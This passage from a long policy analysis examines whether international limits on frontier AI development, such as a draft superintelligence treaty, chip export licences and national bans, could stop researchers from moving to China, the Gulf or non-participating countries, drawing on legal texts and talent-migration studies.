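A researcher needs only one job, so if nine of ten suitable countries join the restriction, she could still go to the tenth. That country can recruit researchers whose work the others have stopped, and it faces less competition for them with each country that joins. It would need employers, computing power and a willingness to grant visas, all of which Switzerland has. Google has had a large engineering office in Zurich for two decades, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices there too. If Switzerland stayed out, a researcher at one of these companies might be able to move there without changing employer, unless American law also covered the company's foreign offices.

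A country's absence from an allied restriction matters more when researchers from participating countries can move there freely. A French citizen can work in Germany without a visa, and a British citizen can do the same in Ireland. A French limit that did not apply in Germany would be about as easy to avoid as a Californian law that did not apply in Texas.

France might not be free to act alone. According to the preamble of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act allows it. National security remains a matter for each country, so a French government could try to justify a ban on that ground. A new EU law would be legally safer and would cover all 27 members at once.

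### Amodei's second and third steps

In September, Amodei proposed a step he called democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In his third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in that order.

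By November, Amodei was describing the democratic step as a job for governments and industry together, and the global step mainly as talks with China. The change matters to researchers because a limit that companies set among themselves would be another voluntary pause, but if several democracies wrote one into law, researchers could not avoid it by changing employers within those countries. They could still go to Chinese employers until the global step succeeded.

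Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* recounts that he had already proposed in June that democracies share supply chains and deny their adversaries access. The Straits Times letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), by a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". American presidents said worse about the Soviet Union and still signed arms treaties with it. The export controls are probably a bigger obstacle than Amodei's language, because China would have to accept a limit on its progress while the United States kept restricting its computing power.

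The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the opposite complaint, that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules that cover more than one group of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an authority with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

### The appeal to the Security Council

On 23 September, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency next year and to seek a single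 set of global standards.

Testing standards could leave researchers free to go anywhere, since a lab that meets them may keep training. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute the day after the meeting, Aguirre (2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

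The UN Security Council could extend a restriction to countries that had not joined it. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it ordered every UN member to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not that country had signed the relevant treaties. A similar resolution on AI could oblige Switzerland and the Gulf states to legislate, though they might do so slowly or badly, as some countries did after 2004. Any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto the resolution.

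### What the draft treaty would forbid

The most detailed draft treaty so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would set up an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other countries would join as parties, meaning states bound by the treaty.

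Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility.

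Under the Sanders-Casar pause, a researcher could keep testing a new training algorithm on small models. Article VIII of the draft treaty might stop her at any scale. It restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or sharply cut the computing power it needs
- ways of spreading training across many places so that it escapes monitoring
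- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

An international office would sort restricted research into two classes. Parties would have to monitor "controlled" research within their jurisdiction and let the office review it, and they would have to prevent "prohibited" research. Another version of the text, *Article VIII* on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls the second class "banned" and defines it more broadly to cover any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, as well as research on approaches to AI other than machine learning.

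A researcher could therefore lose one project and continue another under supervision. Her own government would enforce the rules through a domestic agency, which Article IX requires each party to have, that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. To check on each other, the United States and China could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor where people who used to do restricted work are now employed.

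Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so governments would have a much larger task if they had to track everyone who might contribute.

#### A researcher who moves to a non-party

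The draft has no clause on researchers who leave for a country outside the agreement. It requires parties to prohibit dangerous work "within their borders and jurisdictions". International law lets a state regulate its citizens abroad, so a government could read "jurisdictions" to include them. But nothing clearly requires this, and a government that read the phrase narrowly could let its citizens take jobs abroad.

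Article VIII comes closest by forbidding parties to assist prohibited research, including by hosting it, teaching it or facilitating collaboration. In their notes, Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of those countries that is a party would have to prevent its share of the work. But if a US citizen moved to a non-party and worked there for a local employer on local computers, no party would be hosting the work. Her government might learn of the job from employment monitoring, but the treaty would not specify how it should respond.

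In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) argues that governments already work hard to stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting to enemies, and could do the same with AI researchers. The comparison is imperfect because intelligence officers accept restrictions when they take the job, while most AI researchers joined private companies with no such expectation. Preventing defection to an enemy is also easier to justify than preventing a move to a country that isn't one, such as Switzerland.

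A gentler method is to pay researchers to stay. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests funding them to work on something harmless, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. AI researchers would cost far more, but if only a few hundred were critical, paying even 500 people $5 million a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, much less than a frontier lab spends on chips.

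### Three designs and the exits they leave

In the simplest design, members restrict work on their own soil and do nothing about people who leave. A second design also binds members' nationals wherever they go. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a direct precedent. Its Article VII requires each party to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts by its nationals anywhere, and Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 therefore applies to UK nationals abroad. An AI treaty could use almost the same wording as Article VII.

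Under the third design, participating countries deny chips or trade to those that stay out. The draft treaty combines this with the first design. Parties would refuse most sales of AI chips to non-parties and could impose sanctions or visa bans on countries developing superintelligence. In extreme cases, they could sabotage or bomb data centres in those countries.

In this example, the group is the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. Each column of the table adds a measure to those in the column before it.

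| Employer | Members restrict work on their soil | They also bind their nationals abroad | They also deny chips to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startup, or any lab or office in a member country | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Lab in an allied country that stays out, or a US firm's office there | Open | Open only to citizens of non-members | As before, with few new chips |
| Gulf employer, if its country stays out | Open | Open only to citizens of non-members | As before, with few new chips |
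| Chinese employer, if China stays out | Open | Open only to citizens of non-members | As before, mostly with Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese employer, if China joins | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Restrictions on what a country's nationals can do abroad work better when several countries adopt them. If only the United States did so, an American researcher's French colleague could still go to Abu Dhabi. If France also bound its nationals, she would be as restricted as the American. An Indian engineer with a green card could still go, unless US law treated permanent residents like citizens or India joined.

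Denying chips leaves these jobs legal but makes them less useful to researchers who need large training runs, unless the country has already bought a large stock. Taiwan would have to take part, since it makes most of the world's AI chips. It cannot easily join treaties because few governments recognise it as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material.

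China's membership would rule out Chinese employers for frontier researchers. If members also applied the restriction to their citizens abroad, Chinese citizens working in California could not legally join a lab in the Gulf or Switzerland, and they are a large part of the field. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had in the United States. And if China stopped exporting its own chips to non-members, those countries would have no obvious place to buy them.

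Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted without China, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, and either period could shrink if a few dozen experienced researchers moved to the nearest competitor.

### What the Dutch and Japanese copied

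The American chip controls of October 2022 are one test of how closely partners would follow a US restriction. US officials worried that China would buy its chip-making machines elsewhere, most obviously from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. From 23 July, Japan required licences to export 23 types of chip-making equipment to most of the world. The Dutch followed on 1 September with rules on certain lithography and deposition machines, and later widened them.

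The Netherlands and Japan did not copy the American limits on individuals. Their new rules covered exports of machines and related software and technology. A Dutch or Japanese engineer could still take a job at a Chinese chip plant, provided she did not hand over controlled technology.

The Dutch do have some power over what people do abroad. A 2021 EU regulation requires permission for technical assistance that a person knows will support weapons of mass destruction, including assistance that residents of member states give in other countries. But the rule depends on residence, so it might no longer cover a Dutch engineer who had properly moved to Shanghai, whereas an American who did the same would remain a US person. If partners copied an AI limit the way they copied the chip controls, the result would look like the first design, with the limits on people left to Washington.

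The partners' rules also came nine and eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese companies used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Researchers would gain less from such a delay, because someone who moved to London before Britain legislated would have to stop the restricted work or move again once it did, whereas a machine that reached Shanghai in August 2023 stayed there.

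An AI limit would also require more of a partner country than the chip rules did. The Dutch gave up some sales to one large customer, while France would have to restrain Mistral, its most prominent AI company. France may be reluctant, since in November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU AI Act, partly because all three feared they would hurt European developers.

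### Why the EU AI Act closes no exit

The EU eventually adopted rules for such models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. It can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties begin when a company places the model on the EU market. The Act expressly excludes research, testing and development before that point, and it sets no maximum size for a training run. A researcher in Paris may therefore continue work that a US statute has stopped in California, and the Act affects her employer only when it wants to sell the result in Europe. An American company that sells there has the same duties, so the Act gives her no legal reason to prefer either Europe or the United States for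 her research.

The EU's AI Act could help enforce a future restriction, because the European Commission would already know about some of the training runs that a ban would have to stop. Under the Act, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends.

Other partners would have even less existing law to build on. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Japan passed an AI act in 2025 that promotes research and contains no penalties.

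### Whether governments could agree

The White House is the most immediate obstacle. At the Security Council meeting, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said that worries about losing control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He told allies that the United States wanted to share the technology's benefits with them. Britain and France could restrict their own labs without the United States, but that would mostly send their researchers to California.

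The administration is open to some arrangements with China. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline doesn't commit either country to slow down or affect where anyone may work, but it is one of the preparations that Scher and colleagues recommend. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. However, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into each agreement, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty.

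Research is harder to verify than chips. Satellites can find large data centres, which draw as much power as a small city, but a dozen people developing an algorithm need only an office. Scher says he is not sure a research ban can be verified, and names this as one of the plan's weak points. Employment records would show that a researcher had joined a public company in Zurich, but not that she had joined a secret government project.

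He also warned in August 2025 that tracking people would help much less once AI systems did most of the research. This problem has become more pressing. Amodei wrote this September that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. A secret project would need fewer researchers if its models did more of the work, and inspectors would have to find out what those models were doing.

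A member might also gain by cheating. While the others kept to the limit, it could take the lead and hire the researchers they had stopped. It would not have to break the agreement openly, since a government that prosecuted nobody would attract researchers. American and Chinese auditors inside the riskiest organisations might notice this. Scher's main reply is that cheating brings no advantage, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. But a government that expected to keep control of its AI would still think it had much to gain and few competitors.

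Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among NATO countries and China in which no member can switch off another's chips. He expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, but doubts that even reputation will matter much if countries with advanced AI no longer gain from trading with the rest. He thinks a member would most plausibly withdraw if a non-member that had been far behind bought enough chips to catch up. Researchers who moved to that non-member would help it catch up sooner, so even a few departures could end the restriction for everyone.

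Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months and make the departing country give up its large chip clusters or render them unusable. Their version would protect better against a member that wants to leave and race ahead. It might also make some governments hesitate to join, since they would lose that computing power if they later withdrew. On paper, though, staying out would not protect their chips either, because the draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

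## What limits moves to Chinese and Gulf employers

Suppose the United States and its main partners have all banned the restricted work, but China and the Gulf states have not. A researcher in San Francisco could no longer continue that work at a startup, in her firm's London office or at a French lab. If she is a US citizen and the ban applies to citizens abroad, doing it in Beijing or Abu Dhabi would expose her to prosecution at home. Her colleagues on work visas would escape that risk once they left the country. Their decision would depend on whether they could later leave the new job and what models the new employer could train.

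Researchers who joined a Chinese company would still have to leave the United States to avoid a US ban. ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were all recruiting in the United States in February, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), but a ban would also cover work for a Chinese company in California.

### China's limits on leaving

Since early 2026, some AI specialists at private Chinese companies have needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the employers, citing anonymous sources. According to Business Today (2026), the restrictions cover startup founders, senior researchers and executives, whom officials choose by their relevance to national priorities rather than by job title alone. A researcher therefore can't tell from a job offer whether she will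 need permission to travel.

In September officials began telling some people that the rule also covered their families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the list to grow.

The Chinese State Council's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) took effect on 15 September. Article 4 separately allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this ban, although the two other exit bans it creates last from six months to three years.

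Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials can impose this ban only for an actual violation, not merely because of someone's occupation or employer. The travel approval requirements that Bloomberg described seem to apply even without a violation. Song and Guan still advise companies to review any key employee's plan to join a foreign competitor, and to ask whether conversations or remote access could amount to an export of controlled technology.

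China's export rules may soon become easier for AI researchers to break. On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The additions relate to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). China could restrict the export of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a model that large.

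The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. That would help people who work on open models, but a company that releases a model usually keeps some of its training methods secret. An engineer who knew those methods might need a permit before explaining them to a new employer in California. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

#### Staff and guidance sent abroad

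China's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, which govern outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13 forbids investors to transfer export-banned technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, or giving guidance or training across borders. Investors need permission to transfer technology in these ways if its export is only restricted.

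The word "investors" includes individual residents of China as well as companies. But the article applies only to those making an outbound investment, which means acquiring ownership, control or similar rights in something abroad. An engineer who takes a salaried job in Singapore is probably not making one, although the export rules still apply to what she tells her new colleagues. A founder who sets up a company in Singapore and brings her team from Beijing is clearly investing abroad.

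The rule also affects foreign recruits who never go to China. A Chinese company could offer a researcher from San Francisco a job in its Singapore office, where Chinese border officials couldn't stop her from leaving. But if the company's methods were in the catalogue, it would need permission to send engineers from Beijing to work with her or to have them teach her over video calls. Without that permission, she might spend months rediscovering what her colleagues in Beijing already knew.

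Beijing takes such departures seriously. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, for $2 billion, but the Chinese government made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA.

### Foreign hires and returnees

The technology exit ban applies only to Chinese citizens, and InternetUA describes the travel approvals as covering Chinese citizens and, in some cases, their families. Neither would therefore seem to apply to a French researcher who joined Alibaba. Timewell (2026), writing for Japanese companies, concludes that the exit ban can't stop Japanese staff from leaving. As of 6 November, Timewell had found no implementing rules for the ban and no reported case of officials using it.

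Older laws do allow China to stop foreigners from leaving. Under the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, a foreigner may not leave if she is a suspect in a criminal case, or if a court orders her to stay during an unresolved civil case. An employer that accused a foreign researcher of stealing trade secrets might be able to keep her in China this way. In July 2025, China confirmed that it had barred Chenyue Mao, an American banker at Wells Fargo, from leaving because of a criminal case. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks the range of people China could stop is "quite wide" and potentially arbitrary.

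A returnee's legal status in China depends on her citizenship. Song and Guan explain that a Chinese citizen who has settled abroad automatically loses her nationality when she voluntarily acquires another. A Shanghai-born engineer who became a US citizen is a foreigner in China, while her colleague who has only a green card is still a Chinese citizen.

| Who leaves San Francisco for a Chinese employer | Would a US nationality rule forbid the job? | Could China's technology exit ban apply to her? |
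|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Yes, if the rule includes permanent residents | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | No, once she has left | Yes |
| French citizen on a US work visa | No, once she has left | No |

American law allows a Chinese citizen on a US visa to take the job, but Chinese law may make it hard to leave. A naturalised American may have trouble taking the job under American law, though Chinese law would leave them free to quit.

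### Taking a job that is hard to leave

A short slowdown makes this problem worse. Suppose American labs must stop certain training for a year, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa considers spending that year at a lab in Beijing. The plan makes sense only if she can come back. If she does important work there, Chinese officials may decide that she needs approval to travel, which could make it harder for her to return to San Francisco when the ban ends.

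She would also need to get back into the United States. A green card holder who stays abroad for more than a year without a re-entry permit can lose her permanent residence, and a delay in Beijing could keep her away that long. A visa holder would need an American employer to sponsor her again. The Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

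If the American ban were permanent, a researcher who left would have no frontier job to return to, so travel restrictions would harm her career less. They would still matter if her husband worked in Seattle or her children were at university in Toronto. Someone whose parents live in Hangzhou might see a move to China as going home and mind the restrictions much less.

A researcher who moved to China could still change employers there. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's large internet companies over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's group for building large models, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Recruiters counted only about a dozen Chinese companies that can still afford heavy pretraining, the first and usually most expensive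 stage of building a model, but that is enough for employers to compete for staff.

Pay for the most sought-after specialists has reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, a year. A senior researcher at an American lab may give up more than that in unvested shares by leaving. A Chinese employer determined to hire her could offer more money, but it could not guarantee that she would be allowed to travel.

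The restrictions may also push some people out of China. A young engineer in Beijing who hopes to work abroad has a reason to leave before officials consider her important. Bloomberg's report makes a similar point. China could therefore lose some early-career researchers while keeping the senior ones it is trying to hold.

### Who has already moved

Some well-known researchers have left American companies for Chinese ones in the past two years. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to lead research at ByteDance Seed. Osawa and Victor, in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, ranked him among ByteDance's most significant outside hires in AI. CNBC (2026) places his new job in California, so he could have changed employer without emigrating. CNBC also mentions reports that Alibaba hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind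 to work on its Qwen models.

Tencent has hired two researchers from OpenAI. It made Shunyu Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025, and Yonglong Tian joined in July 2026, as Zheng (2026) reported in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. Tian leads Tencent's work on multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and reports to Yao, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Researchers may find such a move easier when a former colleague is already in charge.

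These moves contradict the claim in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* that nobody had publicly reported a high-profile move from a Western to a Chinese AI company. The press had covered Wu's and Yao's moves before the article appeared, since it discusses travel restrictions reported in May 2026.

Tian started at Tencent about six weeks after the travel restrictions became public, so either the restrictions did not deter him or he had already decided to go. All four moved before the first training pause. Their moves show that Chinese companies can attract senior people from American labs, but four cases are weak evidence of how many others would follow.

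### The Carnegie data on staying and leaving

Better evidence on numbers comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used an older sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Exactly 100 of them had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where these 100 were six years later.

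Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. They had stayed through visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists, many of which collapsed.

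If these 100 researchers were a random draw from a larger group, the share of that group that went to China would probably be between 5% and 18%. They all published at an academic conference seven years ago, and many became professors, so they may not represent the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic today. And throughout those six years, all of them could lawfully do frontier work in the United States.

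Sheehan and Zhuang also found signs that fewer Chinese researchers were coming to the US. In the 2019 sample, 56% of researchers with a first degree from China were at US institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. By 2022, nearly half of the researchers sampled were of Chinese origin, and more of them appeared to be staying in China.

A Carnegie China study released in September 2026 suggests that this shift has continued. In 2022, 27.1% of top AI researchers worked in China and 46.4% in the United States. By 2025, China had 40.6% and the United States 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The 2022 figures differ by a few points from those Sheehan and Zhuang cite, but both sets show China catching up. Many of these researchers are academics. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, notes that Peking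 University and Tsinghua University top the study's ranking of workplaces.

China gained far more researchers from graduates who never left the country than from people leaving the United States. The ten who left for China were about 2.5% of the roughly 400 people in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions.

### Gulf labs and American chips

Leaving is easier in the Gulf states. Emirati and Saudi labour laws allow non-competes of up to two years, which could keep a researcher from joining a local rival but would be hard to enforce in California. A ten-year "golden visa" lets some specialists stay in the United Arab Emirates after they resign. Since 2021, most foreigners working for private Saudi companies have been able to leave the country without their employer's consent.

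Abu Dhabi has three main employers for someone who wants to train large models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon models. G42, a technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, helped develop Jais, an Arabic and English model. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has an institute for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on. In 2025 the university released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which develops the Arabic model ALLaM.

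These labs have trained on a smaller scale than the leading American companies. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

This is less than 40% of the Sanders-Casar threshold, so an American lab could have trained the same model under that pause. A researcher who left San Francisco to work on much larger runs could do so only if her new employer grew considerably, which would require American chips.

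#### What the licences require

Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The requirement applies to American-designed chips wherever they are made, so Nvidia can't avoid it by shipping from Taiwan.

The two countries have also made agreements with Washington. In May 2025 the UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and to keep American technology from being diverted. It also agreed to fund data centres in the United States. That November, Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States, and the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

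That many chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in less than a week. But the public terms of the agreements and authorisations don't limit the size of a training run. Their main purpose is to keep the chips, and access to them, away from China. The Bureau's November rule on remote access has the same purpose.

American conditions have already changed how a Gulf company operates. G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Later that year, Axios reported that an export licence for a Microsoft-run data centre in the Emirates required Microsoft to bar staff from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If new licences contained the same term, a Chinese citizen could lawfully take a job in Abu Dhabi but be barred from the data centre that housed the chips.

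#### Whether a licence could limit training

The Bureau could add a condition to export licences that nobody may use the chips for a run above 10^25 operations without its approval. It can control exports of goods for broad reasons of national security and foreign policy, whereas its power over what US persons do is tied to particular weapons. It can also suspend or revoke a licence it has already issued.

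A company that broke the condition would risk losing its next shipment of chips, and a lab that can't buy new chips soon falls behind. The Bureau might also detect a violation fairly easily, because a run of that size occupies thousands of chips for days or weeks, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle operate some of the largest sites in the region. At a site that G42 ran itself, the Bureau would have to rely more on reports and inspections.

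Chips already in the Gulf would be harder to control, unless their licences allowed conditions to be added later. A lab could also use Huawei chips, although Huawei has struggled to make enough advanced chips for China. Like the Sanders-Casar pause, the condition would not restrict small test runs of new training algorithms.

The condition makes political sense only if American labs have to obey a similar limit. The Emirates would hardly accept a cap on G42 while Meta could train whatever it liked, so a voluntary pause by San Francisco labs would probably not extend to Abu Dhabi this way. If a US statute limited American labs, Washington could ask Gulf labs to follow the same rule in return for chips. The Trump administration has so far preferred to sell more chips to the Gulf, partly to keep Gulf governments from buying Chinese ones.

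If Washington threatened to withhold advanced chips, a Gulf government that valued its supply might stop the restricted work without passing a law of its own, and researchers who had moved there for that work would have to move again. Washington has no comparable leverage over Chinese labs, which already face US restrictions on the best chips and have spent years preparing to do without them.

### Would talent go to China?

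People who oppose a broad restriction often argue that it would hand talent to China. They can point to the hires at Tencent and ByteDance, China's rising share of top researchers and the influence of some people who returned. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Carnegie's sample who left, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on its models and other Chinese ones. Many of the 87 who stayed are capable, but Yang's departure alone had a large effect on the competition between the two countries.

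In a study from the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five or more years in the United States had returned to China.

Those figures are less alarming beside Carnegie's than they sound, because the two studies sampled different people. Carnegie began with researchers in the United States and counted how many left. Johnston and Zegart began with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so their sample was bound to include many who lived in China. That sample can't show what share of Chinese researchers in the United States would return to China.

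Their study also shows that DeepSeek depends little on people from American institutions. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose affiliations they could trace, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers in China. A Chinese lab with a strong team gains less from each recruit, although someone who knows which expensive experiments failed at OpenAI could still save it months of work.

The opposing claim, that few people would go, rests mainly on the 87 researchers who stayed. Other evidence suggests that China struggles to attract people from elsewhere. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, but for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times. China's new controls on leaving are unlikely to make moving there more attractive.

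All of this evidence comes from a time when researchers could do frontier work in America. Someone who turned down a job in Beijing in 2024 was choosing between two frontier jobs. Under a broad restriction, the choice would be between a frontier job in Beijing and different work, or no work, in San Francisco, so more people would presumably choose Beijing. But many would have other options, such as moving to research that remained legal or waiting for the ban to end. A French or Indian researcher would also still have little reason to pick China over the Gulf if the Gulf had the chips.

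In the first year or two, probably few people would move to China, and most would be Chinese citizens. The longer a restriction lasted, the more it would influence people who have never worked in America. A student finishing her degree at Tsinghua might have gone to Stanford and then to an American lab, as many did before her. If American labs could no longer offer frontier work, she might join DeepSeek instead. Rules on departures or US persons would not apply to her, and counts of researchers who left would not include her.

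## How researchers and firms responded to earlier restrictions

No government has yet banned frontier AI research, so there is no data on how many researchers leave because of a ban. But law and policy have closed off other kinds of skilled work, and several studies have measured how people and firms responded. The closest cases differ in who was restricted and what alternatives they still had.

| Restriction | Whom it bound | What stayed open | Closest form of AI slowdown |
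|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on federal money for embryonic stem cell research, 2001 | Scientists who relied on federal grants | The same work with private, state or foreign money | Voluntary pause by the largest labs |
| Cuts to US science funding, 2025 | Scientists in many fields who relied on federal money | Other funders, other work or posts abroad | Voluntary pause that most large labs join |
| Export controls on encryption, 1990s | US companies and people, and anyone using American technology | Development abroad by foreigners without American help | US rules on people and know-how that leave out controlled affiliates |
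| A lower cap on skilled-worker visas, 2004 | Companies bringing foreign staff into the United States | Hiring in foreign offices | Territorial limit |
| Enforceable non-competes in Michigan, 1985 | Employees who had signed one | Jobs in states that did not enforce them | Territorial limit with an easy border to cross |

### When the largest funder withdrew

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any tissue in the body, but obtaining them usually requires destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on existing lines of these cells. Researchers could still create and study new lines with private money, but they could not use federally funded equipment to do so, and federal grants pay for most academic biomedical research in the United States. Bush expected more than 60 existing lines to qualify, but only 21 had done so five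 years later, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

Some politicians feared that stem cell scientists would emigrate. Their best-known example was Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001. He had decided to go before Bush announced limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, though he blamed the political uncertainty beforehand.

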